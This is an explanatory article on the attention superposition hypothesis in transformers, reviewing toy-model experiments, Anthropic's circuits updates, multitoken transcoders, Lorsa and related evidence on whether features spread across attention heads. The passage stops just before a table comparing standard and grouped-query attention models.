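# Attention superposition: are features spread across many attention heads?

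## What does it mean for a feature to be spread across attention heads?

Transformers, the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models, move information between words using small parallel units called attention heads. Attention superposition is the hypothesis that a transformer can carry more attention behaviours than it has heads by spreading each behaviour over several of them. Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan proposed it in a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a collection of preliminary results from the AI company's interpretability team.

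The question matters to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network computes by breaking it into parts that people can understand. Heads are an obvious choice of part, and some have a recognisable function. An "induction head", for example, predicts "Potter" after "Harry" if "Harry Potter" has already appeared in the text. If the hypothesis is right, many other behaviours are spread across several heads, and a researcher who studies one head at a time will see only fragments of them.

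### The attention layer as a sum

Suppose a model has received "Keep it in" and must predict the next word, "mind". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position it maintains a vector called the residual stream, which has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and sometimes tens of thousands in a large one. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. At first, the vector at "in" holds little beyond the word itself, which could precede almost anything. The useful clue is "Keep", two positions back, and only the attention layers can carry information from there to the position of "in".

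A head does this in two separable steps. Its QK circuit determines where to attend. It computes a query from the vector at the current position and a key from the vector at each available position, then takes the dot product of the query with every key. A softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, called the attention pattern. At "in", a head might give 0.8 to "Keep" and 0.1 each to "it" and "in". The OV circuit determines what the head copies. It multiplies the vector at each position by a fixed matrix, and the head adds the weighted sum of the results to the residual stream at "in". If the matrix maps the vector at "Keep" to one that makes "mind" a more likely prediction, the head has implemented a skip-trigram, a rule of the form "if *keep* appeared earlier and the current token is *in*, predict *mind*".

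The whole layer is the sum of its heads. Write xⱼ for the residual stream at position j, Aʰᵢⱼ for the weight with which head h at position i attends to position j, and Wʰ for that head's OV matrix. Then

outputᵢ = Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ · xⱼ · Wʰ

Later layers receive only the sum of the heads' outputs. Suppose that predicting "mind" requires a push of size 4. One head can supply it with an attention weight of 0.8 on "Keep" and an OV push of 5. Two heads can supply it with weights of 0.4 each and the same OV push. Or one head can contribute 6 while another contributes −2. The prediction is the same in all three cases, so training on prediction error alone doesn't favor using a single head.

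Spreading features across heads is sometimes useful. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues noticed that a single head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because its OV circuit processes "keep" the same way whichever later word attends to it. Extra heads remove the confusion, and one per phrase isn't necessary. In this invented example, two heads handle three phrases. When head 1 attends to "keep", it pushes "mind" by +2, "bay" by −2 and "track" by +1. Head 2 pushes them by −2, +2 and +1.

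| Current token | Weight on "keep", head 1 | Weight on "keep", head 2 | "mind" | "bay" | "track" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | 1 | 0 | +2 | −2 | +1 |
| at | 0 | 1 | −2 | +2 | +1 |
| on | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +2 |

The right word scores highest in each row, even though "keep … on track" has no head of its own. However, "track" also gets a stray +1 in the first two rows. (A head with nothing relevant to attend to must still place its weight somewhere, and in language models that is often the marker that opens the text.) The arithmetic shows that a sum of heads permits such an arrangement, but experiments are needed to find out whether training produces it.

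### Superposition in neurons

The idea of packing many things into few units comes from research on neurons, the units of MLP layers. MLPs are the other main kind of layer in a transformer, and they process each position separately. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) assume that a network represents features as directions in a vector space. They acknowledge that "feature" is hard to define satisfactorily, but they mostly use it to mean a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

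A space of n dimensions fits at most n directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can use these extra directions to store more features than it has dimensions if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

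Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a fully active feature also looks like a 31% activation of each neighbour, an effect called interference. The network can filter some of it out with a nonlinear function and tolerate the rest, because sparse features are seldom active together. The whole arrangement is called superposition. Formally, let W be the matrix whose columns are the feature directions. The representation is in superposition if WᵀW, the table of overlaps between features, is not invertible, which is always the case when there are more features than dimensions.

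### From neurons to heads

Jermyn, Olah and Henighan define an "attentional feature" as a relationship between two tokens that corresponds to "linear combinations of attention heads attending between a pair". In the table, the link from "in" back to "keep" is the combination (1, 0), and the link from "on" back to "keep" is (1, 1). He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, call the same thing an "attention unit" to avoid confusion with a direction in the residual stream. If the hypothesis is right, they write, one unit should extend over several heads, and one head should contain parts of several units. The table has both properties, since "track" depends on two heads and head 1 contributes to both "mind" and "track". In a real model, each property needs its own evidence, because a layer can easily have one without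 the other.

Polysemantic heads, which serve several purposes, are easy to find. He and colleagues point out that successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", also take part in forming acronyms, copying and greater-than comparisons. But a head can be polysemantic without any feature being spread across heads, because it is wide enough (64 dimensions in the small model Pythia-160M, 128 in Llama-3.1-8B) to do several unrelated jobs, each entirely within that head. A LessWrong post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, argues more generally that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is only one possible explanation for it. Its clearest example is a network that multiplies two numbers x and y by approximating (x+y)²/4 and (x−y)²/4 and subtracting the second from the first. The network's neurons respond to confusing mixtures of x and y, even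 though it has only two quantities to represent and enough room for both.

Redundancy, where several heads do the same job as backups for one another, is harder to rule out. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), a study of how language models recall facts, reports that many heads often seem to do the same thing on a certain kind of input, and counts this as some evidence for head superposition. Duplication would produce the same observation, even though it takes extra heads and superposition reduces the number needed. Average behaviour may not distinguish the two. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a layer whose heads all had the same attention pattern on average, each levelling off at a weight of about 0.8 on the correct token. On individual sequences, their patterns could differ a good deal, and the effects of the heads did not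 simply add up. The paper treats this as preliminary evidence that the heads divide the work between them.

A job may also need several heads because each one is too narrow. The QK and OV matrices of a 64-dimensional head have rank 64 at most, so the head can compare or carry no more than 64 independent directions. Copying an arbitrary word faithfully may take more than that, in which case the model needs several heads even if it has few jobs to do. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) studies this kind of limit on the QK side. It divides the signal for a relation among many small heads to reduce interference, and identifies when heads become too narrow to work because of their low rank. The interference arises because the residual stream holds far more items than it has dimensions, and it would exist however many heads the layer had.

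Attention superposition in the strict sense therefore requires a layer to have more sparse attentional features than heads, and these features to interfere with each other as a result. If a layer has 12 heads, every feature is a combination of 12 numbers, so a thirteenth feature cannot be independent of the other twelve. Activating one feature must then partly activate another, as with the stray push towards "track". Polysemantic, redundant or narrow heads can all occur without superposition, in a layer that has fewer features than heads.

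### How far the comparison with neurons goes

Neurons and heads are alike in that both are fixed in number and both add their outputs to the same residual stream, where later layers receive only the total. Each unit is also distinct in the architecture, because every neuron has its own nonlinear function and every head has its own softmax. It therefore makes sense to ask whether features correspond to individual neurons or heads.

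Heads differ from neurons in what they contribute. A neuron adds one fixed vector multiplied by a single number (Shone and Dunlap 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). A head adds a mixture that depends on the content at the positions it attends to and can vary along 64 or 128 independent directions. This makes features hard to count. A head that copies thousands of different words might have one feature or thousands, and counting each word separately gives more features than heads in practically any model. A layer is limited by its number of attention patterns, because each head has only one at each position and all of its behaviours must share it. *Progress on Attention*, a later Anthropic update by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, therefore splits the problem into separate questions: how far features extend across the heads of a layer, how many dimensions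 a feature has in the QK and OV circuits, whether it extends over several layers, and whether "where to attend" and "what to move" belong together in one feature at all.

The softmax is another difference. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so attending more to one token means attending less to the others, and one behaviour can suppress another within the same head. This doesn't happen when nearly perpendicular vectors are added together. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, this suppression is also why even a one-layer transformer cannot be understood as a sum of skip-trigrams.

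The neuron side of the comparison became less certain in 2026, when several papers questioned how much superposition neurons show. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) found that about 200 MLP neurons almost completely accounted for how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. Neurons gave as compact a description as the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to untangle superposition. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition had been the wrong explanation for the best-known polysemantic neurons. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B (counting positive and negative activations separately) have one main function, and calls the essay a working hypothesis. In November,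 Shone and Dunlap reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that facts do extend over many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent related concepts. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model with only a 2.9% rise in prediction error, but they still describe some neurons as genuinely polysemantic. A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same error limit to 23 open models. It found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a greater number of them, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest.

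These measurements all concern MLP neurons and do not by themselves settle the question for heads, since one part of a network may have superposition while another does not. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compression in the residual stream but none in the neurons. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's technology chief, likewise regards MLPs as already fairly sparse and tractable but expects attention to need a different tool, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. Neurons without superposition do weaken the original argument for superposition in heads, which was an analogy with neurons. But a layer with only 12 or 32 attention patterns at each position may still have too few for its features.

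## Do toy models show heads in superposition?

Researchers first looked for attention superposition in toy models, which are very small transformers with a single attention layer and artificial training data. They write the rules that generate the data, so they can compare the number of rules with the number of heads.

### Rules that share their first token

In Anthropic's original note, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan trained small models on sequences of random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams appeared more often than chance. They chose rules with the same first token but different endings, such as 0 … 1 → 4 and 0 … 2 → 5, where each number is a token. Such rules, which the note calls "OV-incoherent", pose the same problem as "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". A head that attends to the shared token promotes the same answers whichever token comes later, so it cannot apply both rules correctly.

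When the data contained more of these rules than the model had heads, the trained model used at least two heads for every rule. Jermyn, Olah and Henighan concluded that the rules were in superposition, and warned that studying one head alone could mislead. With a few rules, they could draw a readable diagram of what each head did. With more, the diagrams became too tangled to follow, although the researchers saw hints of a regular underlying geometry.

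Their reasoning assumes that a head must copy the answer from token 0. Two months later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), Tom Conerly, Jermyn and Olah described a way around this. They had not understood the first model's algorithm, so they studied a simpler model with two heads. Head A ignores token 0. It attends from the current token to itself and raises the logit (the score that the model converts into a probability) of the token that would be right if 0 had appeared. If 0 is there, head B attends to it and writes nothing. If 0 is missing, head B attends to the current token and writes the exact negative of head A's output. If head A raises the logit by 10, the two rules give the following results.

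| Current token | 0 appeared earlier? | Head A | Head B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | +10 on 4 | nothing | +10 on 4 |
| 1 | no | +10 on 4 | −10 on 4 | 0 |
| 2 | yes | +10 on 5 | nothing | +10 on 5 |
| 2 | no | +10 on 5 | −10 on 5 | 0 |

If there are ten possible next tokens, adding 10 to the logit of the right one gives it a probability of 99.96%. When the heads' outputs sum to zero, each token gets 10%, which is the correct prediction when the next token is random. A third rule, 0 … 3 → 6, doesn't require a third head, because at token 3 head A learns to write +10 on 6 and head B learns to write −10. Two heads can therefore implement many of these rules without error, provided that each is wide enough to tell the current tokens apart.

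This undermines the count behind the first conclusion, because the layer has two heads and performs only two operations, "predict as if 0 were there" and "cancel if it isn't". Conerly, Jermyn and Olah wrote that they were no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best description, at least in the strict sense in which features are directions in activation space.

Trained models don't divide the work this cleanly, however. According to Anthropic, each head takes a subset of the rules. This could mean, for example, that head A predicts and head B cancels when the current token is 1, and that they swap roles when it is 2. Each head would then push some answers up and others down, so it would look thoroughly mixed if examined alone, even though the layer performs only two operations.

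Mathwin and colleagues later tried to undo such mixing in *Gated Attention Blocks*. They trained a four-head model on five rules of this type, and assigned a rule to a single head if the model still ranked the right token first after they removed any combination of the other heads. Four of the rules passed this test, and the fifth needed all four heads. They then trained an eight-head replacement to reproduce the layer's output. Its learned gates can shut off a head's attention between any two positions, and the training penalises opening several heads' gates for the same pair. In the replacement, each of the five rules ended up in a single head.

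This shows that a layer with enough room, here eight heads for five rules, can keep the rules apart. It is weaker evidence about how the original layer worked, which Mathwin and colleagues did not investigate in detail. They also didn't compare the result systematically with an ordinary eight-head layer, or with a gated one without the penalty, so it remains unclear how much the gates contributed. They set the weights of another model by hand so that two heads of dimension 1 handle three rules, with the third rule using both heads, much as "keep … on track" does in the earlier table. Heads this narrow could not use the July 2023 algorithm for three rules. A one-dimensional head can only write multiples of a single vector, so head A could put at most two different tokens in first place.

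### Two heads with reversed preferences

Heads can also cooperate for reasons other than rules that share a first token. In *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, Greenspan and Wynroe (2023) designed a task in which the current token is always the same and the answer depends on two earlier tokens together. The tokens are the integers from 0 to 11. A sequence that carries a signal ends in 0 and contains exactly two tokens from 1 to 4, possibly the same one twice. There are ten such pairs, and each has its own arbitrary answer. For example, 1 and 4 give 3, and two 3s give 7. The remaining sequences are noise.

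A model with two heads of dimension 5 solved the task perfectly. Each head attended almost entirely to one token, chosen by a fixed priority order. Head 0's order was 2, 3, 4, 1, and Head 1's was the reverse. Because the orders are reversed, the heads always pick different tokens when the two signal tokens differ.

The order also carries information. Suppose the sequence contains a 3 and a 4. Head 0 attends to the 3, which it would not do if there were a 2, so it can promote the answers for 3–3, 3–4 and 3–1 and leave out 3–2. Head 1 attends to the 4, which rules out a 1, so it promotes 4–4, 4–3 and 4–2. The answer for 3 and 4 is the only one that both heads promote. Greenspan and Wynroe regarded this as computation in superposition, with heads that interfere constructively on the right answer.

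Lawrence Chan, who also wrote *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, objected in a comment that one head is enough. Let it attend equally to every token from 1 to 4, and let each token push the four answers whose pairs contain it, by 3 for the doubled pair and by 2 for the others. If the sequence contains a 3 and a 4, the answer for 3–4 gets 2 + 2 = 4, the answers for 3–3 and 4–4 get 3 each, and the rest get 2 or nothing. If it contains two 3s, the answer for 3–3 gets 6 and its nearest rivals get 4. (The equal attention weights halve all of these numbers, which doesn't change the ranking.)

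Chan concluded that the model had no excess of features to fit in, and attributed the split partly to the limited rank of the heads, each of which "basically has to represent 0.5 features". The first point is strong, but the second doesn't fit the model in the post. Chan's table of pushes has four rows, one for each signal token, so its rank is at most 4, and a head of dimension 5 can hold all of it. Greenspan and Wynroe had noted that a single head of dimension 4 or more solves the task. One of them confirmed in reply that two-head models of that width still tended to learn the reversed orders instead of the simpler solution. Training therefore produced the split in those models even though they had enough heads and enough width to avoid it.

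In the same reply, the author conceded that the post had been "pretty sloppy/confused" about the concept, that interference and distributed computation are not sufficient for true superposition, and that the work now seemed much less impressive. The author defended one case, in which two heads of dimension 1 also solve the task perfectly. Chan's solution can't work there because each head can only write multiples of one vector. The combined output of both heads therefore always lies in a plane, and the model must distinguish ten answers within two dimensions. This is real compression, but it comes from the width of the heads, and the original post names it separately as "bottleneck superposition". It is also less clear how the narrow models work, since heads of dimension 1 or 2 in the post sometimes divided their attention between tokens in ways the authors found hard to interpret.

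Greenspan and Wynroe did not vary how often the signal tokens appeared. That would have been the most telling test, because superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition* appears when features are sparse and disappears when they are dense. Chan concluded more broadly from Anthropic's correction that when several heads share an algorithm, the researcher may just not have understood the algorithm, and the model may not be implementing more circuits than it has room for.

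### Five features in two heads

A toy model in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (January 2024) avoids this problem because Jermyn, Olah and Conerly fixed the features in advance. They started with five "true" heads, each representing one attentional feature, and trained a model to imitate all five with only two heads.

Each true head i has OV weights Wᵢ, which are random and then stay fixed. For every training example, the researchers generate a residual stream X filled with random numbers and a random attention pattern Aᵢ for each true head. Both the patterns and the OV weights are highly sparse, meaning that most of their entries are zero. The target is the sum of the five heads' outputs after a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

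target = ReLU(Σᵢ AᵢXWᵢ)

The smaller model receives the five patterns and learns just one thing, a mixing matrix with two rows and five columns. Column i, written mᵢ, contains two numbers that specify how much of feature i goes into each of the two heads. The model uses the same matrix to mix the patterns and to mix the OV weights, so head k has the pattern Σᵢ mₖᵢAᵢ and the OV weights Σⱼ mₖⱼWⱼ. Multiplying these out and adding the two heads gives the output before the ReLU:

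Σₖ (Σᵢ mₖᵢAᵢ) X (Σⱼ mₖⱼWⱼ) = Σᵢ Σⱼ (mᵢ · mⱼ) AᵢXWⱼ

The sum Σₖ mₖᵢmₖⱼ is the dot product mᵢ · mⱼ. When i and j are equal, the term belongs to the target, because feature i's pattern carries feature i's content. When they differ, feature i's pattern carries content meant for feature j, which is interference. A perfect copy for arbitrary patterns and weights would need every mᵢ to have length 1 and be perpendicular to all the others, which is impossible for five vectors in a plane. The model can represent two features perfectly and drop three, or keep more of them and accept some interference. The network in *Toy Models of Superposition* had the same tradeoff, and its table of overlaps, WᵀW, plays the same role as the table of dot products here.

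Anthropic plotted the five learned vectors as points in a plane and found a "striking geometry", strongly reminiscent of the arrangements in that earlier paper. To illustrate the drawback of such an arrangement, take that paper's pentagon, with vectors of length 1, though the trained model may not have learned exactly this shape. The dot product is again 0.31 for neighbouring vectors, and −0.81 for vectors two steps apart. Suppose also that each feature writes to its own output dimension, and that the attended content would produce a 1 there.

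| Active features | Target | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31 |
| 1 and 3 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the ReLU removes the two large errors and leaves two small ones. With two active features, the result can be badly wrong. In the second row, the strongest output belongs to feature 2, which isn't active. The arrangement helps only if features rarely attend at the same time, so the patterns must be sparse.

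The OV weights also have to be sparse. Anthropic tended not to see signs of superposition when they were dense. The update gives no explanation, but a possible reason follows from the formula. If every feature writes to every output dimension, the stray terms are added to the wanted signal. A ReLU can remove a negative error that is alone in its dimension, but it cannot separate an error from a signal once they have been added together.

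This is better evidence than the earlier experiments. There are more features than heads, no algorithm can reproduce all five exactly, and the result depends on sparsity as the theory predicts. According to Jermyn and colleagues, it also helped persuade Anthropic's team to make attention superposition a research priority. It establishes that two heads can usefully hold more than two features if something else computes the patterns. The model has no QK circuit. It adds together finished patterns that it is given, whereas a real head must produce its mixed pattern from queries and keys.

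The mixed patterns can also be negative, but a softmax can't produce negative patterns. In the pentagon, each head needs a negative amount of at least two features. If every number in the mixing matrix had to be positive, the five vectors would have to fit into a quarter of the plane, so every dot product would be zero or more. The large errors would then be positive instead of negative, and the ReLU wouldn't remove them. A real attention layer has more freedom in one way, because it can mix patterns and OV weights differently and put the minus signs in the OV circuit. But it has no ReLU directly after it, so a later MLP layer would have to filter out the errors.

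### Three heads for two regressions

Ordinary softmax heads with trained QK circuits can also end up sharing a computation. In *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, He, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained one-layer attention models to do linear regression on examples in their input. Each sequence contains 40 examples that pair a list of numbers x with a response y, followed by a new x whose response the model must predict. The response is a weighted sum of the entries of x, plus noise. The weights change from one sequence to the next, so the model has to infer them from the examples.

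For a single response, the trained models use two kinds of heads. Positive heads attend most to examples whose x resembles the new one and add their responses, while negative heads attend most to examples whose x points the opposite way and subtract theirs. Together they approximate one step of gradient descent, a standard method for fitting such weights, and predict better than one head can.

He, Pan and colleagues then had models produce two responses at once. The first depends on entries 1 to 4 of x and the second on entries 3 to 6. A model with four heads assigned a separate pair to each response, and each pair ignored the entries that didn't affect its response. A model with three heads had too few for separate pairs, and all three contributed to both responses. The third head was a negative head for the first response and a positive head for the second.

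The round numbers here are invented to make the cancellation easier to follow, but they have the structure of the trained model. The middle columns give the QK weights, which determine how much each head relies on an entry when it compares examples. The last two columns give the OV weights, which determine how much each head adds to each response.

| Head | Entries 1–2 | Entries 3–4 | Entries 5–6 | First response | Second response |
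|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +2 | +1 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

When the QK weights are small, an entry's influence on a response is approximately the product of the two weights, summed over the heads. For the first response, entries 1–2 get 0 + 2 + 1 = 3, entries 3–4 get 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, and entries 5–6 get 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. For the second response, the same three pairs get 0, 3 and 3. So three shared heads compute the same thing as four separate ones, up to a common scale.

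He, Pan and colleagues call this superposition, and expect it whenever a model has more than two heads but fewer than two per response. It doesn't meet the strict definition, because there are only two tasks for three heads, both tasks appear in every sequence, and the unwanted terms cancel instead of leaving interference. The OV weights for each response sum to zero, so three heads provide two independent combinations, which is as many as two responses need. By the same reasoning, ten responses would need only eleven heads. Still, the sharing arose from ordinary training, and it makes single heads hard to interpret. A researcher who tested the third head on the first response alone would classify it as a negative head, and would be wrong about its effect on the second response.

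## Do real language models spread features across heads?

Nobody has a list of the rules that a real language model follows, so researchers must learn a set of features from the model's activations before they can measure how many heads contribute to each one. The result depends partly on how they learned the features.

### Features in a layer's output

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) joined the outputs of all the heads in a layer into one long vector at each token position, then trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to rewrite this vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each head's output has its own section of the vector, so the researchers could calculate how much each head contributes to a feature.

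One feature, from the last layer of a two-layer model, is active in questions that begin with "Which" and makes a question mark more likely. Over 10 million tokens, three heads each explained more than 10% of the variation in its activation. Another feature in the same layer predicts "board" in text that repeats a phrase such as "blackboard", and a single induction head explained 94% of its variation. The layer therefore seems to have some features that are spread across heads and others that are concentrated in one. Kissane and colleagues took the "Which" feature as a sign that SAEs could help to study attention superposition. By itself, the feature shows only that three heads contribute to it, which could also happen if the heads were duplicates of each other.

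An SAE can also make features appear to be spread across heads by merging two features that come from different heads but usually occur together. The design of a dictionary can also rule out spread features. Kissane and colleagues joined the heads' outputs to avoid missing features that combine several heads. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), a study of a model that matches images with text, instead gives each head its own encoder to prevent "cross-head entanglement". Every feature then gets its activation from one head, even if the model spreads features across heads.

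### Restricting each feature to one head

An SAE trained on a layer's output learns what arrives at a position, but not where it came from. *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn et al., 2025) introduced the multitoken transcoder (MTC), which learns both together. It imitates a whole attention layer, and each of its features works in three steps.

An encoder at the source position j reads the residual stream xⱼ and computes a single number, a(xⱼ), which says how active the feature is there. The MTC then moves this number to later positions. It has no attention patterns of its own, so it mixes those of the original heads, using a "head loading" ℓₕ for each head h. Finally, a decoder at the destination i multiplies the number that arrives by a fixed vector d. The feature's contribution to the output is

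contributionᵢ = Σⱼ (Σₕ ℓₕ Aʰᵢⱼ) · a(xⱼ) · d

Suppose a feature has an activation of 3 at "Keep", and two heads at "in" attend to "Keep" with weights of 0.4 and 0.2. If the feature's loadings on those heads are 1 and 2, its mixed weight is 1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.8. A value of 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 reaches "in", where the decoder might use it to make "mind" a more likely next token. Loadings can also be negative, as in the January 2024 toy model.

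Jermyn and colleagues trained MTCs with 100,000 features on an 18-layer transformer. Many features had readable attention patterns. One attended to items that break a pattern, such as a few 2s in a list of 1s. The researchers then trained a restricted version in which each feature could use only one head. At equal error, the average number of active features (L0) was usually two to four times as high in the restricted version as in the unrestricted one. The restricted version's features also looked worse, because they more often connected tokens with no apparent relation. Jermyn and colleagues called the combined result a "moderate update" towards attention superposition.

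Some loss of fit was inevitable. A one-head MTC is an ordinary MTC with all but one of each feature's loadings set to zero, so it can at best match the unrestricted version. The size of the loss is more informative. If a feature uses three heads, the restricted MTC may need three features to replace it, so a factor of 2 to 4 is plausible if typical features use a few heads each. Two heads with identical patterns can't explain the loss, because one of them with a larger loading would do as well as both. But two heads that do the same job with different errors could, since a mixture may match the layer's output better than either head alone.

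The drop in interpretability is stronger evidence, because a restriction doesn't necessarily make features less interpretable. But both results could occur without more features than heads. If 12 heads held 12 features as independent mixtures, there would be no superposition, yet tying each feature to one head would still give worse results. The comparison therefore supports the claim that features are spread across heads, but not superposition in the strict sense.

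Jermyn and colleagues also tested whether "where to attend" and "what to move" belong together in one feature. They trained an encoder as an ordinary SAE, without information about attention, and then moved its features through single heads. These features were much harder to interpret than those of a one-head MTC. They fitted no better, and sometimes much worse, except when very few features were active. This suggests that the two parts are linked, as the definition of an attentional feature assumes.

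### The same information in two layers

A feature might also extend over heads in different layers. To look for this, Jermyn and colleagues trained three SAEs on value vectors, which hold what each head could copy from a position before it applies its attention weights. One SAE was trained on layer 4, one on layer 10, and one on both layers together. At equal error, the joint SAE needed about half as many active features as the two separate ones combined. They called this "significant evidence in our view" of attention representations that extend across layers.

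The saving is large, about what one would expect if nearly every feature appeared in both layers. This shows that the layers share information, but not that their heads jointly carry out one attention behaviour. Both layers read from the residual stream, where information available at layer 4 may still be present at layer 10, so two heads can have related value vectors even if they attend to different places for different purposes. The researchers also chose these two layers because they contained the clearest induction heads, which makes similar content more likely.

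Jermyn and colleagues reported that their experiments together provide "significant evidence of attention superposition". They also asked readers to treat the work like preliminary experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

### Thousands of narrow heads

Before the MTC, Anthropic's team tried to replace an attention layer with a much wider one, in which each feature would have its own head. Some of the new heads implemented skip-trigrams or induction, but the team could not solve the training problems. He et al. made a similar idea work with low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa).

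A Lorsa head attends much like an ordinary head, but its OV circuit has only one dimension. It reads one number from each position, sums these numbers using its attention weights, and writes the result along one fixed direction. At each token, only the heads with the largest results contribute to the output.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
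| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate QK circuits per layer | 96 | 256 |

The last row is much smaller than the second because groups of 64 or 128 Lorsa heads share a QK circuit. He et al. found that narrower QK circuits worked badly, and giving every head a full-sized one would have taken a lot of compute. Lorsa learns its own QK circuits, whereas an MTC reuses the original attention patterns. When the researchers made Lorsa keep the original QK weights, its unexplained variance rose slightly, from 11.3% to 12.4%.

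To trace each Lorsa head back to the original heads, they expressed every original head's output as a combination of the Lorsa heads' outputs. This gave each original head a share in each Lorsa head, averaged over more than a million tokens. For each Lorsa head, they then counted the fewest original heads whose shares added up to more than 90%.

| Original heads needed | Share of Lorsa heads |
|---|---|
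| One | about a half |
| Two | about a quarter |
| Three | about an eighth |
| More than three | about an eighth |

These figures are for Pythia-160M only and show no clear trend across layers. In the main text of the April 2025 version, He and colleagues put the proportion of units spread over several heads at "about 25%" and cite the appendix that contains this distribution, but the proportion there is about half. About a quarter of units need exactly two heads and about a quarter need three or more, so the 25% may count only one of these groups. In the abstract of the version published at ICLR 2026, He and colleagues mention the comparison with the original heads but give no figure.

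The 90% rule counts a Lorsa head as spread whether it gets 88% of its output from one original head or draws equally on two. Because the rule uses averages, it also counts a Lorsa head as spread if the head depends on one original head in computer code and another in ordinary prose, although Lorsa may have merged two features in that case. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) states more generally that successful applications of SAEs and Lorsa "do not constitute direct hypothesis tests" of superposition.

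Lorsa has since become part of a larger tool, the Complete Replacement Model, which replaces attention layers with Lorsas and MLP layers with transcoders. The group behind Lorsa introduced it in February 2026, according to the project page of OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium*. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced a public version for Qwen3-1.7B that can also trace why a Lorsa head attends where it does. The interpretability site Neuronpedia lists about 16,000 Lorsa heads per layer for this model, with 64 active at once. A circuit in a replacement model consists of Lorsa heads and transcoder features, so it doesn't show how many original heads each step used. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) instead presented a tool for inspecting the original heads.

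### Shared features or duplicate heads?

One Lorsa head in Pythia-160M predicts a repeated "you", for example after "thank" if "thank you" has already appeared. It draws almost equally on two original induction heads in layer 5. These heads may share one feature because the layer has too few heads, or they may be redundant. The MTC results are ambiguous in the same way, since the MTCs' induction features rely mainly on known induction heads.

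Heads that look redundant can still differ. Kissane and colleagues compared two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small. When a single token matches earlier text, the first head attends to the word that followed it last time. The second mostly does this only when at least two tokens match. The researchers took real text with these longer matches and replaced one of the matching tokens with a random one. The second head's average attention to the predicted word fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the first head's remained at 0.43. A feature that draws on both heads could therefore combine a general rule with a stricter one. This division of labour wouldn't require superposition either.

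Some spreading also appears to be avoidable. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training GPT-2 and OLMo further to make their attention sparser. Afterwards, far fewer heads were enough to explain 90% of each model's behaviour on a copying task. Redundancy in the original models would explain this well, but the result doesn't prove it. The extra training may have changed how the models copy, and a layer might have room to concentrate one task in a few heads, but not every task.

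### Standard and grouped-query attention

How widely features spread across heads may depend on the type of attention. In standard attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, which many recent models use to save memory, several query heads share one set of keys and values. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared Pythia models, which use standard attention, with Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention.

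The models had three tasks: to identify who receives something in a sentence with two names, to continue a repeated sequence of random tokens, and to recall facts that all the tested models in a family knew. Venkatesh disabled heads one after another, starting with the most important, until performance had dropped by 80%. The table shows how many heads this took in the larger models.

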